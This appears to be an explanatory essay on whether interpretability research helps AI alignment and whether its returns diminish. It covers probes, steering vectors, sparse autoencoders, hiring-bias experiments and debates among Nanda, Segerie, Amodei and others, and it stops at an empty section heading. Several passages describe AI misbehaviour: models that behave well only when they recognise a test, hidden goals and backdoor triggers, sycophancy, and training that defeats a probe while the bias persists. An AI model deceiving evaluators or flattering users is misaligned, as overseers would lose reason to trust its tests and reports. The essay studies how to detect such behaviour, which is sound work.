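# Interpretability research: how widely it helps with AI alignment, and whether its returns diminish

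## What do "paying off" and "diminishing returns" mean for interpretability research?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, mainly by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Such research is needed because developers design a training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of internal settings until the network performs well. When training ends, nobody, including the developers, has an explanation of how the network works. Many researchers hope that such an explanation would help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. People disagree about how widely it helps and whether the field still needs more researchers.

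Suppose a company screens job applications with a language model (a neural network that reads and writes text), and someone there suspects the model of favouring one group. The company can give the model pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often each version gets an interview. This is a black-box method, which means it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes down. If the company has access to the model's internals, it can also look for where the network represents an applicant's race or gender and alter that representation.

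Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did both. In stripped-down tests, an instruction not to discriminate brought the gap between groups close to zero. They then added details a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men. Keyword searches and a review by a second model found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. When they found the patterns inside the network that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them, the gap fell below 2.5% in every case.

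This result is partly a success for interpretability. The internal edit corrected the bias, but the paired résumés found it and showed that the correction had worked. The edit was also made only on models whose internals anyone can download. Karvonen and Marks tested the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the outside. A company that rents its hiring model over the internet can likewise test for bias by swapping names on résumés, but it cannot edit the model's internals.

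Black-box testing can also be refined. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of hiring bias in anonymised résumés, collected judgements in two ways, either as a bare verdict or score or with two or three sentences of explanation first. Comparing the two lets researchers measure whether explaining changes the bias, without having to trust the explanation.

### The basic tools

When a language model processes a résumé, it turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds a contribution. These numbers are called activations. A real model has thousands of them for each word, but this example uses three.

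A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "this applicant is a woman". Networks rarely use a single neuron (one number in the activations) for each concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed combinations of many activations. Their working assumption is that concepts lie along straight directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, collects evidence for this assumption and a fair number of counterexamples.

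One way to find a direction is to subtract one set of average activations from another. If the average activations are (3, 1, 2) over résumés with women's names and (1, 2, 2) over résumés with men's names, subtracting the men's average from the women's gives (2, −1, 0), which points from "man" towards "woman".

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and these three numbers can serve as its weights. The women's average activations give a score of 2×3 − 1×1 + 0×2 = 5, and the men's give 2×1 − 1×2 + 0×2 = 0. A sensible threshold is 2.5, halfway between the two scores. A new résumé with activations (3, 0, 5) scores 6, so the probe labels the applicant a woman. In practice, a learning algorithm usually picks the weights from labelled examples, but the sum and the threshold work the same way.

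A steering vector is the same kind of direction, but the researcher adds it to the activations or subtracts it from them while the model is running. Subtracting it from the new résumé gives (3, 0, 5) − (2, −1, 0) = (1, 1, 5). The probe's score drops from 6 to 1, and the third number, which might carry something about the applicant's experience, doesn't change. The model then continues its computation with the altered numbers. Subtracting the full vector overshoots, though, because a score of 1 puts the applicant on the men's side of the threshold. Subtracting only 0.7 of it gives (1.6, 0.7, 5), which scores 2.5, exactly on the threshold. Karvonen and Marks made this edit, apart from a rescaling step, at every layer and every position in the text.

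A successful probe shows that gender is readable from the activations, but the information could be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the hiring decision. To find out, a researcher has to intervene and see whether the decision changes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) steered models along a direction that corresponds to an applicant's expertise, and hiring outcomes shifted in all the models tested. This is evidence that the direction influences hiring decisions, but it isn't a full explanation because, as Barez and colleagues point out, pushing on one direction can disturb several features at once.

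Probes and steering vectors share a weakness, which is that someone has to think of the concept beforehand. A company that worries about gender will check gender. If its model is marking down people who took two years off work, nobody will notice. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, often with four to eight times as many entries as there are activations. In the standard version, training minimises

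‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where h is the original list of activations, ĥ is the rewritten version, each z is the strength of one dictionary entry, and λ is the price of using entries. The left-hand term rewards accuracy and the right-hand term rewards economy, so with a high enough λ the autoencoder has to make do with a handful of entries for each word. No one tells it what the entries should mean. A person, or another language model, looks afterwards at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and gives it a name, which may or may not be the right one.

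Features are the things a network represents. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation, so it shows how the network gets from one feature to the next. In the hiring model, a circuit might run from the part that detects the name, through parts that pass on gender information, to the part that makes the answer "yes" more likely. One well-studied circuit in real models consists of two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text. One head records, at each word, which word came before it. The other uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it, so the model can continue a repeated pattern. Circuits are the most detailed kind of explanation available and among those that take the most work to find, and most methods for finding them explain the choice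 of a single word.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that seeks the internal computations that cause a behaviour. By Barez and colleagues' standard, a probe qualifies only when it is combined with an intervention.

### What counts as an alignment problem

An unfair hiring model is a fairly mild alignment problem. A model might also have a hidden goal, one that its developers did not intend and that its ordinary outputs do not reveal. It might deceive people, for example by behaving well only when the input looks like a test. Training can also leave a model with unwanted traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical assistant that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice when the patient says it was probably just stress. People can also misuse an obedient model, for example by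 asking it for help building a bomb. Developers use the same probes and steering vectors against misuse as against the other problems, so it belongs in any assessment of those tools, although some would not count it as an alignment problem because the model is doing what its user wants.

Output tests work much better for some of these problems than for others. With enough résumés, researchers can measure hiring bias by counting which applicants a model selects for interviews. But output tests would miss a goal that affects a model's behavior only in circumstances nobody has thought to test, so the case for looking inside the model is much stronger there in principle. Interpretability results on bias, good or bad, are therefore little evidence of how well the research will help with deception.

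Interpretability also doesn't settle what a model ought to do. It might show that a hiring model gives graduates of a certain college higher scores because it uses the college as a proxy for race. The company and its lawyers would still have to decide whether the college should count at all.

### How the field got here

Early research on interpreting modern neural networks focused mostly on images. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to, and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones. Probing became popular between about 2016 and 2019, largely among language-processing researchers who wanted to know what grammar a network had learned. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme, which treats a network as a collection of understandable features connected by understandable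 algorithms.

Language models then became the main object of study. Researchers worked out the copying circuit described above, and found that a small network trained to do addition on a clock face had learned a method built from Fourier transforms (sums of waves). Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) remark in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that people understood this method only in retrospect. By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Hopes were high that year, and Bereska and Gavves described the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

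Since then, part of the field has adopted more modest goals. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for the real safety goal. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave one of the reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). In work at Anthropic on a model that could tell when it was being tested, simple steering had proved more effective than complex methods. A few months earlier, Nanda had discussed his change of mind with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. According to Wiblin's summary, catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to get by, provided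 that other techniques fill the gaps. Other researchers still want a complete account of how models work and are willing to spend heavily on it.

### Total, comparative and marginal value

Whether interpretability "pays off" depends a lot on what it is compared with. Sharkey and colleagues offer a useful starting point with their definition of understanding. They say a person understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Insight with no practical use would not count as understanding under this definition.

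The total value of interpretability is everything the field contributes compared with a world without it. The hiring study adds to that total. It is hard to say how large the total is for safety in general, and Barez and colleagues call the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

A method's comparative value is how much more it achieves than the best alternative would have on the same job. It therefore depends on the baseline, the simpler method that the new one has to beat. Karvonen and Marks found that their edit to a model's internals worked better than four anti-bias instructions. That doesn't show that it beats every black-box method, meaning one that works from outside the model. A company could also delete the names, for example, though Karvonen and Marks gave some reason to doubt that option too, because models showed a racial gap even when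 the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network. As a rule, Google DeepMind's team starts with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and tries something more complex only when those have failed. Steering and probing work on internals, so the team's distinction between simple and complex methods differs from the one between black-box and internal methods, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion.

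Marginal value, or the marginal return, is the extra benefit from one more researcher or one more dollar. Returns diminish when that extra benefit falls as the field grows. Take two imaginary fields, with benefit in arbitrary units:

| | Researchers | Total benefit | Average per researcher | Added by the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Field B | 5 | 40 | 8 | 6 |

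Suppose field A has done 25 times as much good as field B, and its average researcher has achieved more too, but it has less left for a newcomer to do. A donor with money for one salary should choose field B, even though closing field A would be a disaster.

The hiring case shows how this can happen. Karvonen and Marks published their code, so any company that runs an open model can now try their edit without anyone funding another study. The benefit grows with each company that uses the edit, but a second team that rediscovered the gender direction would add almost nothing. A team that studied age or disability, which Karvonen and Marks left out, would add much more. The marginal return therefore depends on what the next researcher works on as well as on how many researchers there already are.

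Diminishing returns are easy to confuse with low returns. If a method never worked well, its first and hundredth researchers both achieved little, so its returns were low but had not diminished. Returns can also diminish and still be the best available. If the next researcher in field A had added 7 units instead of 1, the donor should have chosen field A, no matter how much more the early researchers had added. In a young field, returns may even rise for a while, because the first tools make later researchers more productive.

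For this reason Barez and colleagues advise anyone planning a large investment in mechanistic interpretability to estimate its marginal gain in safety relative to other uses of the same resources. Google DeepMind's team says that "on the margin" more researchers who share its goals should take the pragmatic approach. This claim is about what the next researcher should do, and it could be right whether the field has too many people or too few.

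## Why would understanding a network's internals help with many alignment problems?

Supporters of interpretability expect one set of tools to help with problems as different as hiring bias and hidden goals, whereas a test for hiring bias measures only that. They think many alignment failures are hard to deal with for the same reason, which is that people can see what a model does but not why. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) describes the difficulty of knowing whether a model's decisions reflect sound reasoning, accidental correlations or misaligned goals.

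With its premises written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many alignment failures have a cause inside the network, such as a representation of gender that affects hiring decisions, or a goal that the developers did not intend.
2. Different internal causes can produce the same outputs on every test that people run, so the outputs often don't show which cause is at work.
3. Tools that examine the internals can tell these causes apart, and the same tools work for many kinds of failure.
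4. People who know the cause of a failure can correct it, or at least decline to deploy the model.

It would follow that better tools of this kind help with many alignment problems at once.

How much the outputs conceal is a matter of degree, which a calculation with invented numbers makes clearer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is a deceiver, which behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and suppose it recognises every test. An honest model would pass 1,000 tests and so would the deceiver, so after 1,000 passes the chance is still 10%. Now add a probe that flags 80% of deceivers and 5% of honest models. If it flags this model, the chance that the model is a deceiver rises to

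(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%

and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2%. The probe has done something that no number of tests could do.

But suppose the deceiver fails to recognise one test in a hundred and misbehaves on it. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Ordinary testing would almost certainly catch it, so the probe would add very little. The argument for looking inside is therefore strongest for failures that a model hides almost perfectly.

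### Nanda's list of uses

In 2022 Nanda, then at Anthropic, listed every argument he had heard for why interpretability would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* now has 20 entries. He wrote it in one to three hours and said that many of the entries overlap. Most of the 20 fall into four groups.

Several entries concern auditing, in which a developer examines a model after training and deploys it only if the examination finds no sign of misalignment. Nanda thought auditing for deception in particular might be feasible even if interpretability turned out to be harder than he hoped. An auditor wouldn't have to understand the whole network, and might learn enough from the circuits and features found in scattered parts of it.

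Interpretability might also improve training. Human raters usually reward a model for its answers, whatever its reasons for giving them. If they could see the reasons, they could reward a medical assistant that tells patients the truth because it is true, and mark down one that does so only when the patient seems to like bluntness. A bolder proposal is to add an interpretability tool to the training objective, which would penalize the network whenever the tool detects something bad.

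Under this proposal, training may remove what the tool detects without removing the problem. The gender probe in the earlier example had weights of 2, −1 and 0, so the third activation did not affect its score. If training penalises any gap between the probe's scores for women's and men's résumés, it might end with average activations of (2, 1.5, 4) for women and (2, 1.5, 0) for men. Both averages give a score of 2.5, but the third activation still differs between the groups, and later layers can use it to discriminate as before.

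A small group that rated Nanda's list disagreed about whether to use interpretability tools to audit finished models or to train them. Nanda preferred audits. He reasoned that a deceptive model gets no feedback on how its internals look, so it can't learn to disguise its thoughts. Others wanted to use the tools during training. They granted that a sophisticated deceiver might fool the tools, but argued that a crude one couldn't, so if sophisticated deceivers always start out crude, training would never produce one. Both sides may have a point, but developers who have trained a model against a tool have less reason to trust that tool in an audit, so they can't simply add up the benefits of the two uses.

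A smaller group of entries concerns predicting future systems. Nanda's example is the copying circuit described earlier, which forms rather suddenly during training and brings a jump in the model's ability to continue repeated patterns. Someone who understood why such jumps happen might foresee the next one.

The remaining reasons involve persuading and coordinating people. A clear example of a model that seems aligned but is actually deceptive would help convince sceptics that the problem is real. Nanda thought such an example might bring in more researchers or make it easier to agree on a slowdown.

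The raters' favourite entry, which fits none of these groups, describes interpretability as a "force-multiplier" because seeing why a model gives a misaligned answer speeds up the rest of researchers' work. Nanda warned that the ratings were off the cuff.

Rohin Shah, who according to Wiblin heads artificial general intelligence safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has a similar view. Speaking for himself in 2023, he called his company's interpretability work mainly a bet on creating "affordances", or new abilities that other alignment methods can use. One such method is debate, in which models criticise each other's arguments. If a tool could verify what topics a model was thinking about as it answered, the opposing model could attack its internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. Shah said it was unclear how much this would add to ordinary cross-examination. Interpretability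 could also help investigators determine, after an accident, whether the model was deceiving people, exploiting a loophole in its task, or just ignorant of a relevant fact.

If Shah is right, interpretability only has to make debate work better, not outperform it, so the right comparison is between debate with and without interpretability. He was still optimistic in December 2025, when he told Wiblin that researchers can work on interpretability now and improve it by trial and error, before AI systems become powerful enough to take over.

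### A scanner for AI models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the broadest version of the case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), where he traces many problems to our inability to see why a model does what it does. Developers can't predict or rule out harmful behaviour they didn't intend. They discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, only by trying them. Lenders can't use AI to assess mortgages where the law requires an explanation of each decision. The public debate about AI risk also suffers, because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought, so the debate rests on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others find laughable.

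Amodei thinks models are worth testing from the outside, and Anthropic does so. But he compares testing for deception this way to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer might tell you something, but it would be foolish to rely on it.

Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would be highly likely to find many different faults, including a tendency to lie, a desire for power and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the faults and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

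Radiologists know what a tumour looks like on a scan because surgeons have operated on patients and found tumours. Amodei says in the same essay that nobody has seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. This is part of his argument for building the scanner, but it also leaves few confirmed cases to check the scanner against. He concedes that there is still a gap between finding features and circuits and using them to reduce risk. By his figures, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would put the share found at 3% at best. Amodei was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic also hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. More than a year later, Barez and colleagues still thought it unclear whether mechanistic methods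 are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) defended the field from a university researcher's point of view. He said that claiming engineers can manage without theory is like claiming epidemiologists don't need genetics. He also gave counterexamples to the claim that interpretability has never improved anything. Zeiler and Fergus used their method for studying image networks to find a better image classifier in 2013, and the discovery of the copying circuit led to better versions of state space models, a different design for language models.

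These examples are about making models more capable, but Potts wrote that he still had no success story for safety. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's system prompt. As far as the public knows, none of this work used circuits or features. Potts added that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail.

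Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability "in a broad sense". Under a definition that wide, interpretability is almost bound to be useful, since every improvement to AI involves some analysis. His essay is good evidence that studying networks is useful, but much weaker evidence that interpretability helps with many alignment problems, and he advises the field to diversify away from AI safety.

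### Is a long list of uses a strong case?

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list entry by entry and rejected most of it. Segerie had taught interpretability and regretted sending so many students into it. He complained that a list of benefits is not enough, and that supporters should also explain why the benefits outweigh the possible harms and the loss from neglecting other work.

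The chance that at least one of twenty uses will work depends on how independent they are. If each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all twenty depended on whether people can reliably tell what a network's features mean, and the chance of that were 10%, the chance of any success would be at most 10%, however long the list. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Segerie makes a related point about the raters' favourite entry, speeding up other alignment research. He agrees that interpretability could do this, but only if the other theories of impact succeed, and he thinks almost all of them are invalid.

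Segerie also argues that a programme with many goals will serve each of them poorly, because it is very hard to optimise for several things at the same time. For nearly every goal on the list he names something more direct:

| Goal | What interpretability might offer | What Segerie would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Inspect a trained model for misalignment | Question the model and test its behaviour |
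| Better training | Reward good reasons as well as good answers | Train the model to reason in explicit steps |
| Prediction | Foresee sudden new abilities | Measure abilities directly and read the latest research |
| Coordination | Show sceptics evidence of danger | Work on governance and talk to experts |

He is persuasive about prediction. Researchers noticed the jump in copying ability because they regularly measured the model's performance during training. Interpretability work then showed that the jump coincided with the formation of a particular circuit, but it didn't predict the jump.

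Even if Segerie is right about every row, a general tool could still be a better use of research time than direct work if it helps with enough problems. Suppose a year's work on the tool reduces each of four problems by 3 units, while a year's direct work on any one of them reduces it by 10. Direct work does more for any single problem, but the tool does more good overall, by 12 units to 10. If the tool helps with only three of the problems, its total drops to 9 and direct work does more. The tool's total also drops if other people's direct work has already dealt with part of each problem, since only the additional reduction counts.

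Segerie also doubts that looking inside a model would reveal the causes people care about. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that a model is dangerous, or just that it is good at recognising guns. A model that would seize power if it got the chance may not have a plan to do so yet, in which case an auditor who searched for one would find nothing. Segerie borrows a comparison from the researcher Evan Hubinger, who wrote that a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. In other cases, the explanation may lie outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, the recipe explains much of what the model does.

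### Uses that nobody can foresee

In a comment beneath Segerie's post, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to this way of judging research. He argued that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have had trouble naming the practical benefits of astronomy. Ngo thinks interpretability is the most promising route to a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and that this is reason enough to pursue it.

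Segerie answered that the argument proves too much and that people still have to examine each research programme in detail. Ngo then said that he would look for basic science with deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality, and he thought interpretability had all three. Another commenter suggested that researchers who want a theory of deep learning should work on one directly. Ngo disagreed because he thought the existing mathematical theories do little to connect networks with the real world they learn about.

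Ngo's reply is a good reason not to demand a finished list of applications before funding any research. But people remember electricity and forget the lines of basic research that led nowhere, so the historical examples make basic research look more likely to succeed than it is. Ngo also doesn't say how much interpretability research there should be, and he agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah. He thought it better to have several possible uses in mind than to plan backwards from a single fragile one.

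Segerie had partly changed his mind by about January 2025, when he graded the claims in his post one by one. He thought he had been too confident that sparse autoencoders would fail. Their progress surprised him, as did the success of simple probes at catching models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. He also thought he had probably been wrong to fear that interpretability would mainly help make AI more powerful, and that he had been too dismissive of the value of understanding for its own sake. He was less attached to his complaint about pursuing many goals at once.

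His central claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He said he was unsure about this but still leaned towards it. He couldn't name one mechanistic technique that beat conventional methods on a realistic task, except for tasks that are themselves about interpretability. Karvonen and Marks's edit to hiring models, published in 2025, is a possible counterexample.

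### Are networks too complex to explain?

Some critics see a deeper problem than a shortage of applications. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave because the research rests on a flawed assumption. Networks may be too complex for anyone to explain their behaviour through mechanisms. Potts describes a similar worry, that faithful explanations become more complex as systems do, until they are useless to people.

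Research on GPT-2 small, a small language model, illustrates the problem. Researchers found a circuit that explains why the model completes a certain kind of sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". Segerie estimates that explaining the circuit and how they found it would take a three-hour video. The analysis covers only one word, and it doesn't explain why those two names were candidates in the first place.

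*The Limited Upside of Interpretability* goes further, arguing that an AI agent acting in the world may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict its behaviour faster than running it in that same world. Coarser models might still make reliable predictions of a limited kind.

Potts replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be much easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This slightly overstates the case, because the mechanisms inside a network are, as Amodei puts it, grown more than built. But researchers have big advantages over biologists, because they can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that a network's workings may also separate into levels, which would let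 researchers study how a model represents a chess position without first explaining every small circuit underneath.

Complexity is a much bigger obstacle to some uses of interpretability than to others. Karvonen and Marks needed only the directions for race and gender to reduce bias, and could ignore nearly everything else in the network. To certify that a model has no hidden goal, someone would have to rule one out everywhere in the network, and a catalogue of 3% of its features isn't enough for that. So complexity is a serious objection to using Amodei's scanner to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker objection to probes and steering vectors.

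### What understanding leaves undecided

Even a complete explanation of a model's behaviour would not settle what the model ought to value, as with the hiring model that favoured one college. Segerie raises a similar difficulty with proposals to check that a system is "actually aligned", because it isn't clear what to check for.

Understanding a danger does not remove it. Segerie points out that atomic bombs are still dangerous even though people know exactly how they work. He also quotes Shah on a weakness in the case for auditing, which is that even if an audit stops one careful company from deploying a dangerous model, a less careful company following the same approach might deploy its own. The audit then prevents a disaster only if it also persuades other companies or if a government steps in.

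### A test of breadth

Interpretability can look more broadly useful than it is because the term covers many different tools. If a probe helps with bias and a circuit explains an arithmetic error, supporters can credit both to "interpretability" and say that the field helps with many problems. A fairer test is whether the same tool or finding improves results on several distinct problems, beyond what the baseline achieves.

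A probing method that worked for both bias and deception would count as helping with more than one problem, even if each probe needed its own labelled examples. Success on hiring bias in five languages wouldn't count as success on five problems. The baseline should get similar effort, and where interpretability supports another method, that method should be compared with and without it. Karvonen and Marks's edit has so far beaten a few written instructions on a single problem.

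*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this sort of comparison. It argues that interpretability has overhead that black-box methods don't, so researchers who judge their work against black-box baselines will keep whatever beats them and abandon work that would have produced understanding. The warning is fair, and basic research may be worth continuing for years before it passes any such test. But the claim that interpretability already helps with many alignment problems is a claim about results, which the test measures. The kind of discovery Ngo has in mind could also pass. If someone worked out how networks come to represent other people's beliefs, and this led to better methods against both sycophancy and deception, the finding would pass even if nobody had foreseen either use.

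## Does interpretability reduce bias and unfairness in practice?

Bias is one of the easier alignment problems for testing interpretability, because researchers can count a model's decisions before and after changing its internals. They first have to decide what to count. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a certificate. Sixty of the men and 30 of the women have it, perhaps because employers mostly sent men on the course. A model that selects exactly the certificate holders for interview will select 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

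Demographic parity requires both groups to have the same interview rate, and this model fails it badly. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, so qualified women must have the same chance of an interview as qualified men, and unqualified women the same chance as unqualified men. The model meets this requirement because it makes no errors. To reach parity with the same 90 interviews, it would have to interview 45 men and 45 women. Even with the best choices, it would turn away 15 men who have the certificate and interview 15 women who don't. Every qualified woman would then get an interview, but only 75% of qualified men would.

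Other numbers lead to the same conflict. Suppose a model interviews a share t of the qualified applicants and a share f of the unqualified ones, and that t and f are the same for men and women, as equalised odds requires. In a group where a share q is qualified, its interview rate is

qt + (1 − q)f = f + q(t − f)

If q is 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, their interview rates differ by 0.3(t − f). The rates are equal only if t = f, in which case the model selects applicants no better than chance. So when a larger share of one group is qualified, any useful model has to break one of the two requirements.

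*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) mentions a third standard, counterfactual fairness, under which a prediction should stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes. Tests with paired résumés measure roughly this. The certificate model would pass such a test even though it interviews twice as many men as women. A researcher who looked inside it could confirm that it relies on the certificate and ignores gender. Whether the employer should accept the 60–30 split depends on why so few women have the certificate and what the employer owes them, neither of which a researcher can learn from the model's activations.

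### Locating bias and erasing it

Vig and colleagues studied where gender bias arises inside GPT-2, an early language model. In one example, given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13. They left "nurse" in the sentence but gave one component of the model the value it would have had with "man". The change in the ratio measures how much of gender's influence passes through that component. The technique is called causal mediation analysis because the component mediates between the word and the prediction.

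In sentences where the small version of GPT-2 had to work out whether "she" referred to, for example, a nurse or a farmer, altering 10 of its 144 attention heads had as much effect on gender bias as altering all of them. A network with random weights showed hardly any effect, so the bias came from training. On these sentences, it was about four times as large in the biggest GPT-2 as in the small one. These results were good evidence about the cause of the bias, but finding the responsible heads did not remove it. The results also concerned the model's choice of words, not decisions such as hiring.

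A separate line of research, concept erasure, tries to remove a protected attribute from the activations. The method in *Null It Out* (2020) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations, then removes the direction that the classifier relies on. It repeats these steps on what remains, because several directions usually carry some of the information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 such rounds with a single projection based on the difference between the groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well and disturbed the rest of the representation less.

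*LEACE* (2023) supplied an exact formula for changing activations as little as possible while making their averages the same for men and women. No linear classifier can then predict gender better than a constant guess. This guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the data used to compute the edit. For example, if an activation is 0 for every woman, +1 for half the men and −1 for the other half, the averages are equal, but checking whether the activation is zero still separates the groups.

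The conflict between fairness criteria reappears here. Suppose one activation is 1 for every applicant with the certificate and 0 for everyone else. It averages 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, so it partly predicts gender. If this were the only activation, standard LEACE would have to erase it, and the model would lose the information about who was qualified. A variant that requires knowing each person's gender subtracts 0.15 from every man's number and adds 0.15 to every woman's. Both groups then average 0.45, but equally qualified people have different numbers, 0.85 for a man and 1.15 for a woman.

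*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that linear methods can't avoid this dilemma. When the attribute and the task are associated, an edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both in the whole population and among people with the same task label must also remove every linear trace of the task. The algebra is the same as for interview rates, with average activations in place of t and f.

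To study medical privacy, they tried to hide whether a patient's chest X-ray showed a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the erased data was worse at guessing whether a patient had a chest tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, though, the tubes were still detectable. They also built an eraser that works separately within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost. In a hiring model, choosing between these two erasers would closely resemble choosing between demographic parity and equalised odds.

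### Deleting irrelevant features by hand

Erasure requires someone to name the attribute in advance and label examples of it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed SHIFT, which requires neither. A person reads through the features a classifier depends on and deletes those unrelated to the task.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested a method for removing unwanted cues from a classifier on an extreme case of gender bias. From a collection of professional biographies, the researchers took only male professors and female nurses, and trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model to tell the professions apart. Gender predicted the correct answer every time, so nothing in training favoured profession over gender. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found a circuit of 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. They looked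 at texts that activated each feature and at the words it promoted, judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the task, and set those to zero. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data to recover any lost accuracy.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

| Classifier | Correct profession | Correct in the worst of the four groups | Answer matches gender (50% = no link) |
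|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Restricted to 20 job-related keywords | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| After deleting 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| After deletion and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

SHIFT, which uses sparse autoencoders, made the classifier perform almost as well as one trained on balanced data, without using any such data. The same procedure did not work with individual neurons, because almost none of them had a meaning that a person could judge.

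SHIFT did not do better than a much simpler method, however. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique posted online, describes a classifier trained on biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. Using activations from an early layer, it got 93.7% of professions right, and 89.2% in the worst group. With the layer Marks and colleagues had used, word deletion reached 86.5%, still close to SHIFT without retraining. The critique also reports that deleting just ten features, all located where words first enter the network, raised accuracy to 85.6%. SHIFT may therefore have worked mostly by detecting words such as "she".

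A commenter who accepted this criticism worried that SHIFT might fail wherever word deletion fails, but added that reading the features could expose an unwanted influence nobody had suspected, whereas word deletion only helps someone who already suspects gender. This advantage is the most interesting thing about the method, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the researchers built the link with gender into the data themselves.

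### Turning features up and down

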